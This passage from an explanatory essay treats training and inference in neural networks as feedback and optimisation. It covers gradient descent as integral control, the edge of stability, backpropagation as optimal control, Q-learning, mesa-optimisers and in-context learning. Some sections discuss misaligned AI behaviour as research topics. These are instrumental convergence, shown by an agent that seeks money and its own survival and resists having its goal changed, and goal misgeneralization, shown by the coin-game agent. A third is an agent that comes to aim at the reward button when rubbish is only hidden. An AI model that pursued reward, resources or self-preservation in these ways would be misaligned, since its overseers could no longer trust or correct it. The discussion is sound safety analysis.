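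Byrnes also doubts that the brain's loops have set points in the engineer's sense. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus helps control hunger. It responds to at least three chemical signals, from an empty stomach, a full gut and body fat, and its output affects pain tolerance and heat production as well as the desire to eat. This is feedback, but he finds no clear place where the brain subtracts a measured value from a desired one. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes points to a literature on "settling points" as an alternative. The heated room is an example, since it settles under the rule u = 8 − 0.4T, which contains neither a reference value nor a comparison. A hunger circuit could likewise keep weight fairly steady without storing a target weight. This is a sound objection to the diagram of a governor, but it doesn't make feedback any less important.

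He is also right that the account of pleasure risks being empty, because one can explain any pleasure as correcting a shortage, whether of beautiful views or of heroin. Such explanations are informative only if they can be tested, for example by checking whether people who have seen plenty of beautiful views this week look for fewer.

Powers's test can show that someone defends a variable, but not where the goal came from. Byrnes points out that if people who lack iodine prefer iodised salt, they may have inherited an iodine governor, or they may have learned that they feel better after eating certain foods.

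#### Does planning reduce to set points?

Byrnes's best-known counterexample is a person who doesn't drink now to avoid needing a toilet later. The bladder's error is zero then, so its governor should not influence the choice. This refutes a theory in which loops respond only to present errors, but not one in which they respond to predicted errors. For example, a heating system with a weather forecast can start warming a house at noon because the night will be cold, even though the house is already at its 20-degree target.

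Adding prediction lets a control-loop theory keep the set point, but the set point then explains less of the system's behavior. The heating system also needs information about how fast the house loses heat and how much heat its heater can supply, and a person needs far more knowledge than that.

A loop that always acts to reduce its current error can fail when reaching a goal requires a detour. Suppose a dog is two metres from food that lies behind a long fence, and it must walk five metres away from the food to reach the gate. A loop that always reduced the distance to the food would keep the dog pressed against the fence. Once the dog has a route, it may be controlling its progress along that route, but finding the route required comparing whole paths, including ones on which the distance to the food first grows. Byrnes makes a similar distinction between keeping a quantity at a happy medium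 and winning at chess. Planning can produce reference values for lower loops to hold, as Powers's hierarchy suggests, but finding a plan is a different process from holding those values.

#### Learned desires

Much the same is true of learned desires. Nobody is born wanting a bank balance, but adults defend one quite effectively against disturbances, and a higher loop could set its reference value. That leaves open how money became something to control. Under reorganisation, random changes continued until some vital error fell, which is a slow way to learn to control money. Learning from reward can credit the steps that led to relief. In one of Byrnes's examples, an animal that has warmed itself by pressing a lever can want to press it again because it expects the relief.

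He adds that people learn many things, such as how to spell, that don't belong to any governor. A defender could reply that spelling well avoids embarrassment. That may be why a child makes an effort, but the child can't work out the order of the letters from how embarrassed they feel.

These arguments show that a mind made of set points needs a good deal of extra machinery, but not that Byrnes has identified the right machinery. One of his reasons is that he already has a detailed model of the brain that fits what he knows, which is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't share the model. To accept that a governor exists, he asks for a particular group of cells with traced connections and experiments that confirm its role. It would be fair to hold his own reward signals to the same standard.

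#### Would set points make AI safe?

Slime Mold Time Mold consider control systems more stable than AI agents built around a reward function. Byrnes quotes their claim that "instrumental convergence is not a problem for cybernetic agents". Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as money, influence and their own survival.

His counterexample is a man called Joe, who learns that a mob boss will try to kill his two children in exactly ten years. Joe would save money, befriend the police chief, take care to stay alive and avoid anything that might make him stop caring. If humans are cybernetic agents, as the bloggers believe, cybernetic agents can behave this way.

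The example works, and it is stronger than Byrnes makes it. Joe's goal is as limited as a thermostat's, since he wants exactly two living children. But he can never be sure of reaching it, and extra money might always raise their chance of survival from 99% to 99.5%. Giving an agent a set point therefore doesn't limit what it will do to make sure of reaching it.

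## Training as optimisation and as feedback

Each step of gradient descent starts with a measurement of how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The measurement is called the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. If a slope is 3, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights:

w(t+1) = w(t) − αg(t)

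Here g(t) is the gradient at step t and α is the step size. This optimisation procedure is also a control loop.

### Gradient descent as integral control

After any number of steps, the weights equal their starting values minus α times the sum of all the gradients so far. The controller that brought the heated room to 20 degrees also acted on a running sum of errors, which engineers call integral control. *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods* (Hu and Lessard, 2017) shows that gradient descent is pure integral control. The system under control is a function that takes in weights and returns a gradient, the controller adds up the gradients, and the reference value is a gradient of zero. Ben Recht (2026) teaches feedback and learning together for this reason in *Advanced Simplicity*, a post for his graduate seminar on the two subjects.

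The loop can work without being given the best weights in advance. Like the heater with its running sum, it can stop adjusting only when the error, here the gradient, is zero. But a zero gradient does not guarantee a low loss. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 5. The loss is half the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. If both weights are 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 12.5, yet the gradient is zero because changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. Gradient descent would never leave that point. Starting from random weights makes this case very unlikely, but a zero gradient still doesn't show that the loss has been minimised.

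The step size has the same effect as the gain of the heater. Suppose the loss for a single weight is 5(w − w\*)², where w\* is the best value. The slope is 10(w − w\*), so it rises by 10 for each unit of distance, and the curvature is 10. Each step multiplies the distance from w\* by 1 − 10α:

| Step size α | Multiplier | Distance from the best weight, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125: halves each time |
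| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.73: oscillates and shrinks |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.33: oscillates and grows |

The first and last rows have the same multipliers as the heated room at gains of 0.4 and 2. In general, gradient descent on a loss of this shape becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/α.

A loss with many weights is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. If a second weight has a curvature of 0.1, a step size of 0.19 brings it only 1.9% closer to its best value with each step, so halving the distance takes 36 steps. A larger step size would make the first weight unstable.

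The heavy-ball method, a form of momentum, eases this problem by adding a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Hu and Lessard show that this puts a lag compensator in the loop, a standard component that strengthens slow signals and weakens fast ones. It multiplies a steady push by about 1/(1 − β) and a push that reverses at every step by about 1/(1 + β). With β = 0.9, the steady push along the flat direction becomes ten times as strong, while the back-and-forth push in the steep direction falls to 53% of its original strength. The limit on the curvature rises from 2/α to 3.8/α, so the steep weight remains stable for step sizes up to 0.38.

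Nesterov's method also responds to the change in the gradient since the last step. Hu and Lessard classify it as lag compensation plus all three terms of the standard industrial controller: the error, its sum and its rate of change. They use the rate-of-change term to explain why the method works on some bowl-shaped losses where the heavy-ball method fails to converge.

This explanation came decades after the methods and mostly recovers what people already knew about tuning them. But it lets the two fields share proofs, and researchers still use it. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (2026) treats the whole family of these methods as linear controllers in negative feedback with the gradient. The correspondence is exact, so it is hard to dispute that training contains feedback.

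### The edge of stability

Textbook theory suggests choosing a step size α small enough that the curvature stays below 2/α throughout training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that real networks reach this limit and continue to train. They tracked the sharpness, the curvature in the steepest direction, while training networks on small photographs. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time. After about 215 more steps, the loss shot up. Training then recovered rather than diverging, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered around the limit.

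In another run, cutting the step size partway through raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped near 300, so the step size had been holding it down. A small enough step size avoided the limit altogether but slowed training. One network needed 3,700 steps with such a step size and 1,000 with a larger one.

At the time nobody could fully explain the recovery, but the network with two weights gives a simple picture of it. Many pairs of weights produce the correct output of 5, including 1 and 5, or 2 and 2.5. The sharpness at each pair is w₁² + w₂², which is 26 for the first and 10.25 for the second. With a step size of 0.1 the sharpness limit is 20, so gradient descent cannot settle at 1 and 5.

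If it starts nearby, at 1 and 5.1, the error goes from 0.1 to −0.17, 0.29 and −0.49, and reaches −6.7 at the ninth step. Then the swings die away, and the weights settle at about 1.6 and 3.1, where the sharpness is 12.4. This happens because each step multiplies w₂² − w₁² by 1 − α²e², where e is the error. Since the error is squared, swings in both directions bring the weights closer together in size, which lowers the sharpness. The effect is strong for large swings but almost absent for small ones.

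Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the same process for networks in general. Swings along the steepest direction push the weights towards regions of lower sharpness, with a force proportional to the square of the swing. In a real network the sharpness then tends to rise again, so the cycle repeats. Averaged over the swings, the weights follow

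dw/dt = −α(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² the average squared size of the swings. To find σ², they asked what value would make the downward push of the swings exactly cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise. The resulting curve stayed close to the actual path of the weights over thousands of steps, while the usual smooth approximation, which leaves out the second term, drifted away.

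The derivation is informal and doesn't explain why sharpness tends to rise in the first place. It also covers only training that uses all the examples at every step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness didn't level off when training used such batches, although step size and batch size still affected it.

The 2024 paper reasonably calls this an "automatic negative feedback mechanism", but it is not a control loop in the sense that separated the thermostat from the marble, because no part of the training program measures the sharpness or compares it with 2/α. The gradient, however, is an explicit measurement and can be wrong. If a programmer reverses its sign by mistake, the same update rule raises the loss.

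### Backpropagation as optimal control

A large network has billions of weights, and nudging each one separately to find its slope would take billions of runs. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Control engineers had the method first, when Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson independently developed gradient methods around 1960 for problems such as finding the flight path that takes an aircraft to a given altitude in the least time. Such problems belong to optimal control, the study of how to choose a sequence of inputs to a system that minimises a chosen quantity, here the time taken.

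Training a network can be treated as an optimal control problem in which each layer is a moment in time. The numbers passing through the network are the state of the system, the weights are the control inputs, and the loss is the final cost. The engineers' method then computes a costate, or adjoint, for each layer, which measures how much the final cost would change per unit change in the state at that layer.

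Let the two-weight network have weights 2 and 3, with input x₀ = 1 and target 5:

1. **Forward pass.** The first layer gives x₁ = 2 × 1 = 2 and the second gives x₂ = 3 × 2 = 6. The error is 1 and the loss is 0.5.
2. **Backward pass.** The costate at the output equals the error, so p₂ = 1. A change in x₁ reaches the output multiplied by 3, so p₁ = 3 × 1 = 3.
3. **Gradients.** Each weight's slope is the costate after it times the state before it. For the first weight this is p₁x₀ = 3, and for the second it is p₂x₁ = 2.

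Raising the first weight by 0.01, to 2.01, confirms the result. The output becomes 6.03, and the loss rises by about 0.03, to about 0.530.

Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, derives backpropagation in this way and finds the derivation easier to follow than the usual one. It also explains why the error signal can shrink or grow too much in deep networks, a well-known difficulty in training them. The backward pass multiplies the costate by a weight at every layer, so weights of 0.9 leave only 0.5% of the error signal after 50 layers, while weights of 1.1 make it 117 times larger. Control engineers meet the same problem when they calculate how early inputs affect the end of a long flight.

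According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation of backpropagation in 1962, using only the chain rule of calculus. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that machine-learning researchers then reinvented the method several times before David Rumelhart and his co-authors made it famous in the 1980s. Yann LeCun set out the connection with optimal control in 1988. Dreyfus showed in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990) that joining all the training cases into a single large network turns learning into a standard optimal control problem.

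*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) complicates the description of deep learning as "a control loop" by treating training as the design of an open-loop controller. It pictures every training example as its own copy of the system, with all the copies receiving the same weights, which cannot depend on how any one copy is doing. This is compatible with Hu and Lessard's closed-loop account, which follows the weights from one training step to the next as the error comes back and changes them. The open-loop account instead follows the signal from layer to layer, through weights that are already fixed, with no error returning to correct it.

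A network can have feedback on the second clock too. In *The least-control principle for local learning at equilibrium*, Meulemans, Zucchet and colleagues (2022) add a controller during learning that pushes the network's internal values until the output is right. The weights then change so that less pushing is needed. In the two-weight network, the smallest pushes that bring the output from 6 to 5 are −0.3 on the first layer and −0.1 on the second. The first layer then gives 1.7, and the output is 3 × 1.7 − 0.1 = 5. Each weight changes in proportion to the push on its layer times the value entering it, which is −0.3 for the first weight and −0.1 × 1.7 = −0.17 for the second. Backpropagation would change them in a similar ratio, 3 to 2.

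Meulemans and colleagues got results competitive with standard methods on several benchmarks, and they think the brain may learn in a related way. In ordinary backpropagation, however, the error never affects the network's internal values while the network is computing an answer.

### Learning through an environment

In both of those examples the correct answer was available from the start, whereas reinforcement learning learns only from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) uses two distinctions to place reinforcement learning within control theory.

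Some control problems specify a reference value or path to follow, such as the temperature set on a thermostat, while others specify only a quantity to maximise or minimise. Reinforcement learning deals with the second kind. For example, someone building a walking robot can't say in advance how each limb should move, but can specify that it should go forward, stay upright and avoid damage. Adaptive controllers also differ in how they choose actions. They can learn a model of the system and calculate their actions from it (the indirect approach), or improve their actions from experience without building a model (the direct approach).

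Their main example is Q-learning, which is direct. The learner keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. After each action it sees the reward r and the next state x′, and makes the correction

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β(r + γ max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a))

where β sets the size of the correction (it is not the momentum fraction) and the maximum is over the next actions b. Suppose heating a cold room earns nothing immediately but leads to a warm room, which the learner values at 10. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, its estimate for heating goes from 0 to 4.5, 6.75 and 7.9, and approaches 9. The bracket is an error, and each correction reduces it.

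Christopher Watkins proved that for a finite number of states and actions, the estimates converge to the true values if the corrections shrink at a suitable rate and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The last condition has no counterpart in training on a fixed dataset, where a language model gets the same next passage whether its last prediction was good or bad. A Q-learner's actions determine its data, so if it never tries the heater, it gets no information about what the heater does. The feedback loop therefore runs through the environment as well as the weights.

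This makes reinforcement learning fit the cybernetic picture better than training on examples does. The phrase "optimisation solver" suits it less well, though, if a solver is supposed to find the optimum. Recht (2026) argues in *At least it's an ethos?* that exact solutions are out of reach for nearly every decision problem with many steps and uncertain measurements. People use approximations instead, and can't be sure that these solve the original problem. He adds that even an exact optimum can be fragile. In a counterexample by the control theorist John Doyle, a controller that is optimal for its model can become unstable when the model is very slightly wrong. Training can therefore accurately be called optimisation, but that doesn't guarantee much about the result.

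### What the objective leaves open

Even when training reaches the lowest possible loss, it can leave a network's outputs on new inputs undetermined. Suppose a network has two inputs and returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example the inputs are both 1 and the correct output is 1. Any weights that add up to 1 then give a loss of zero, so the objective does not distinguish between them. But if a new case has inputs 1 and 0, the weights (1, 0) return 1, the weights (0, 1) return 0, and (0.5, 0.5) return 0.5.

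The solution that training reaches depends on the starting point and the update rule, neither of which appears in the loss. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount here, because their slopes are always equal. Starting from (0, 0) it ends at (0.5, 0.5), and from (0.6, −0.2) it ends at (0.9, 0.1). A modern network has far more freedom than this, so minimising the loss cannot by itself explain why the network does well on inputs outside its training data. An explanation also has to include the network's structure, the variety of the examples and the path that training took.

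The edge of stability may partly explain how well a trained network performs on new inputs, because it favours flatter solutions. But flatness makes no difference to that performance in the earlier example, where all the pairs of weights that fit compute the same function, 5 times the input. Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors say explicitly that they do not claim any link between sharpness and performance on new inputs.

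The same gap can appear in the goal a trained agent seems to pursue. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so it had not simply broken down. As with the two inputs that were always equal, the agent had received the same reward in training whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

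### Is reward what the agent is after?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is a signal that changes the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. An agent trained with rewards therefore need not want reward, though people often assume it will. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about seeing and grabbing rubbish. A desire for the button itself would grow only if thoughts about the button had led to rewarded actions.

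The arithmetic of a common training method supports him. Suppose a robot grabs the rubbish with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. If it grabs the rubbish and gets reward r, the method raises w by αr(1 − p), where α is the learning rate. With α = 1 and r = 1, w becomes 0.5 and p becomes 0.62. The reward appears only as a multiplier in the update, so the network need not receive it as an input, and the trainer can remove the button after training without changing how the robot acts.

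One objection is that some agents do aim at reward. A Q-learner chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, and other systems predict future rewards and search for actions that bring more of them. This is a good objection to any claim about all of reinforcement learning. But if someone stops a Q-learner's training and then changes what earns a reward, it keeps choosing actions by estimates based on the old rewards.

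A more worrying reply is that an agent that knows a lot about its own training could come to aim at the button press itself. If the trainer sometimes presses the button by mistake, say because the rubbish is only hidden under a rug, an agent with that aim will get more reward than one that aims at a clean floor, and enough such cases would strengthen the aim. Turner's argument doesn't need to rule this out, and I don't see how it could.

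He claims that reward does not automatically become a goal, and in the case of the hidden rubbish, the details of training could make it one.

Evolution offers an older parallel. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, yet animals pursue food, warmth, mates and safety. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Where hotels light up the shore, many crawl inland and die. Like the agent that ran past the coin, they follow a cue that matched the selected outcome during selection. People who understand evolution still use contraception, so knowing what a process selected for doesn't make someone adopt it as a goal.

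The parallel between evolution and training has limits. Selection acts on genes, which only guide the growth of a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network's own weights. Trainers can also add examples that separate the coin from the end of the level, while no one made a similar correction for the turtles. And people learned about natural selection too recently for selection to have had much effect on how they use that knowledge, while a network may keep training long after it has picked up information about how its trainers score it. Evolution is therefore good evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another, but weak evidence about how often training will do the same.

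## Whether a trained network itself optimises or controls

Natural selection produced both the turtle's crawl towards the light and the human ability to compare several plans before acting, but only the human ability involves search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the same distinction for trained networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches through options, such as possible outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

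A system can be produced by optimisation without optimising anything itself. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and its designer may have searched through many shapes to find it, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The same is generally true of image classifiers. Training optimised their weights, but the finished network only turns a picture into a label. If training produces a network that does run a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training loss but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ.

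Under this definition, a system can get good results without being an optimiser. One can always invent an objective that a system maximises. A bottle cap, for example, maximises an objective that scores 1 for doing exactly what a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. The agent that ran past the coin may have been searching for routes to the end of the level, or it may have learned a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles. The two would look the same on an ordinary level, so telling them apart requires testing the agent on unusual levels or examining the network's internals.

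### Selection, control and recovery

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, questioned whether the definition should exclude everything that doesn't search. In *Selection vs Control* (2019) he distinguished two kinds of optimisation. In selection, a process can try a candidate, evaluate it, discard it and try another, and only the final output counts. In control, every action is final, so a thermostat that overheats a room can't go back and heat it differently.

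A chess program both selects and controls. Before each move it examines many continuations, scores them and discards nearly all of them, which is selection. It is also a controller, because it can't take back a move in a real game. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model and calculate its steering from a formula, so it can hit the target without comparing alternatives. A network that does no searching may therefore still be a very capable controller.

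Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) proposes a different test, which is to disturb the system and see whether it recovers. Flint defines an optimising system as one that moves from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if it is disturbed on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (y² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05 and a first guess of 1, the estimate goes to 1.2, 1.33 and 1.39 on its way to 1.414. If someone overwrites the 1.33 with 2, the next estimate is 1.2, and the estimates then rise towards 1.414 again. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change.

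A bottle cap fails this test because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A ball in a valley passes, and Flint accepts it as a weak case of optimisation. He rules out a network that recognises faces in one pass from input to output.

| System | Did optimisation produce it? | Does it search while running? | Selection or control? | Does it recover from a disturbance? |
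|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes, if its designer compared shapes | No | Neither | No |
| Thermostat and its room | Yes, if an engineer tuned the gain | No | Control | Yes, the room returns to its settling temperature |
| Chess search program in a game | Partly, if training or tuning set its scoring rule | Yes | Control of the game, through selection among moves | Yes, against a weak enough opponent |
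| One pass through an image classifier | Yes, in training | Not in general | Neither, though a controller could use its output | No |

The boundary of "search" is less clear than the table suggests. To minimise (w − 3)², one program might try many values of w, while another solves 2(w − 3) = 0 and returns 3. Both are optimisation solvers in the ordinary sense, but only the first searches. The research page *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition of an optimising system is yet generally accepted. Anyone who claims that a network optimises therefore has to name the procedure it runs.

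### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The best-studied candidate for such a procedure is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model usually continues with "small". These models are transformers, networks that hold a list of numbers for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Their attention layers update each token's list with a weighted sum of information from other tokens.

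von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied a numerical version of the task. Suppose the input contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The output is always twice the input, so the answer is 6. Gradient descent could find this by fitting a single weight w to the examples. With half the average squared error as the loss, a step size of 0.2 and a start at 0, w goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The prediction for the query goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25.

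An attention layer can produce the same predictions without storing w. It multiplies each example's output by that example's input and by the query, then adds up the products and scales the sum:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

The factor 0.1 is the step size divided by the number of examples. The layer makes the same calculation for each example and subtracts the result from that example's output. The outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain when w is 1. A second layer applies the rule to these errors and adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5 to the prediction, raising it to 4.5. Each further layer can perform another step of gradient descent.

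Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down attention weights that do this exactly in a simplified layer without softmax, the usual normalising step. They then trained such a layer from scratch to see whether it would learn the same weights. Most of their experiments used problems with ten examples of ten numbers each, generated by a random linear rule, and they never gave the layer the same problem twice.

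On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that performed as well as either. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together.

This is strong evidence about that layer, because it compares the weights as well as the answers. But a single layer of this kind can do little except add up products like the ones above. Deeper networks are less constrained, and in the experiments they did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs along the steepest directions, which lets progress along the flat directions catch up.

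Von Oswald and his co-authors call the trained networks mesa-optimisers. The term is reasonable if a gradient step counts as searching, although a one-layer network takes only one step and never checks whether the loss fell. The objective is also narrow, because it is only to fit the examples in the input. The experiments give no evidence of a goal concerning the outside world.

The constructed network also fails Flint's test. If someone changes its prediction from 3 to 10 after the first layer, the later layers still add 1.5, 0.75 and so on, because they use the examples' stored errors and don't use the current prediction. The prediction therefore approaches 13 instead of 6.

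A different construction, in *Transformers with Signatures* (2026), would recover from such a fault. One token stores the current estimate of the rule, and each layer compares that estimate with the original examples and adjusts it. In the two-example problem, without the construction's penalty on large weights, if w were changed from 1 to 5, the next three layers would move it to 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375, back toward 2. The paper proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Comparing the two constructions shows that a network can run gradient descent without being able to correct a fault in its own calculation.

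### What language models do with examples

Accurate answers alone can't identify the procedure a network uses, because several algorithms could produce equally accurate ones. For example, the transformer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) fitted rules with 20 unknown weights almost as well as least squares, the standard method for finding the weights that minimise total squared error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, when least squares is exact, and 0.0006 after 40.

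*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope and needs fewer steps than gradient descent. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a transformer trained on a very simple problem got its answer mainly from a formula, without improving a guess step by step. That network solves an optimisation problem without searching, like the program that solves 2(w − 3) = 0.

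Unfamiliar problems are a better test, since a general algorithm should still work on them. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer learned to solve sets of 20 equations with 5 unknowns. When the researchers changed the range of target values, gradient descent performed far better than the transformer. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), researchers altered examples to push a transformer towards a chosen wrong answer. Least squares gave clearly different predictions from the same altered examples. These transformers had probably learned methods suited to their training problems, whereas von Oswald's single layer, which could implement fewer other methods, stayed close to gradient descent.

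All of these networks were trained only on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) studied LLaMa-7B, a 7-billion-weight language model trained on ordinary text. Their main argument concerns the order of the examples. Basic gradient descent adds up the slopes from all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But LLaMa's predictions changed when the researchers rearranged eight examples in its input, and they changed more than they did under variants of gradient descent that are sensitive to order.

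Shen and colleagues also trained the model further on the examples it would otherwise have received in its input. The words the model rated most likely differed between the two methods. Further training also needed many more examples to do well. On a news-classification task, its accuracy was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512.

The order effect rules out an exact equivalence with basic gradient descent, but some part of the model could still do something similar. Shen and his co-authors also make a weaker argument, based on the number of zeros in the weights. Von Oswald's construction, scaled up to LLaMa's size, needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMa's have far fewer. But a network can spread the same calculation over full matrices by mixing its coordinates, so the lack of zeros doesn't rule it out. Shen and his co-authors could test only a few candidate parts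 of the model, and they concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for the parts of a model responsible for in-context learning. Each attention layer contains several units called heads. Earlier researchers had found that some heads carry a compact code for the current task, called a "function vector". Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a model's internal values can make the model give opposites without any examples. Other heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

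Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads in 12 language models, with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, by replacing each head's output with its average. On tasks with ten examples, disabling the function-vector heads did the most damage, especially in larger models. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random ones, as long as the researchers spared the heads that also carried function vectors. These results look more like recognising a familiar task than fitting a new rule. But the experiment doesn't show how the function-vector heads calculate the vector, so it doesn't rule out a solver there.

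*Learning without training* (2025) describes in-context learning by treating the effect of the examples as an implicit change to the weights. This popular description is compatible with almost any mechanism. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and the examples change that input from 3 to 4.5. The output is 9, just as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had become 3. The same arithmetic works for harmful and helpful changes, so showing that the implicit change lowers a loss requires separate evidence.

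The dispute was still open in 2026. *When Context Sticks* (2026) presents gradient descent, function vectors and Bayesian inference (working out which task is likely, given the examples) as complementary accounts. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves both like gradient descent and like a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), the theory is unsettled even for the simple functions on which in-context learning reportedly succeeds. Small transformers can run a solver, and some learn to. This is unproven for large language models, and the models in the most direct tests were far smaller than today's leading ones.

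### Networks with a solver built in

Engineers can avoid this uncertainty by building the solver into the design. Hubinger and his co-authors give TreeQN as one example, an agent whose network builds a small tree of possible futures and scores them before it chooses an action. Von Oswald and his colleagues suggested an attention layer that returns the optimal solution to its regression problem instead of taking one step towards it. *MesaNet* (2025) applies this kind of optimisation to sequences such as text.

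A deep equilibrium model, a design from 2019, applies the same layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. If the layer computes 0.5z + x and the input x is 3, then z goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 and settles at 6. If z is overwritten partway, it still settles at 6, so the network passes Flint's test. But when z has many values instead of one, the point where it settles need not minimise anything, so a network that settles is not always optimising.

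Energy-based models do have an objective. The network assigns an energy E(x, y) to each pair of an input x and a possible output y, and the energy is low when the two fit together. Inference is a search for a y with low energy. Flint's square-root program is a tiny example, with E(x, y) = (y² − x)². For x = 2, the energy is zero at both 1.414 and −1.414, and the starting point determines which of them the search finds. An ordinary network trained with squared error on both answers equally often would tend to return their average, 0, which is wrong.

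Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes that machines should plan before they act. A world model predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, a cost function assigns that outcome an energy, and the machine searches for the sequence with the lowest energy. The paper also includes a faster mode that goes from perception to action in a single pass. The search is attractive mainly because it can run longer on harder problems, while an ordinary transformer does a fixed number of layers of work for each token.

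Errors in the energy function can also mislead the search. Suppose the learned energy is accurate for plausible answers but is wrongly lowest at y = 50. A short search that starts near a plausible answer may never reach 50, but a thorough one will find it and return it. A stronger solver can therefore make the answers worse unless the energy function improves too. Demski makes a related point about planning, that a search can do no better than its model of the world allows.

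#### Ma's derivation of transformer layers

Yi Ma's research group works in the other direction, starting from an objective and deriving a network from it. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), the group's objective for the tokens' internal values Z is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) measures roughly how many bits it takes to encode all the tokens together at a given precision. Rᶜ(Z) measures how many it takes if each token is encoded using a set of simpler patterns. ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries, and λ sets how heavily they are penalised. A high score means the tokens differ from one another overall, but each lies close to a simple pattern and has few non-zero entries.

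An approximate gradient step that reduces Rᶜ has nearly the form of an attention layer, and it pulls tokens towards the patterns they resemble. A second step shrinks the entries by a threshold and sets small ones to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, an entry of 1.0 becomes 0.7 and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0. Alternating the two steps gives a network much like a standard transformer, in which every layer has a stated function.

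This makes the network easier to interpret, but the patterns still come from ordinary training, for example on labelled images, and each layer takes only one approximate step. The derivation gives a good reason to build a network this way, but it doesn't show that a language model trained in the usual way optimises the same objective.

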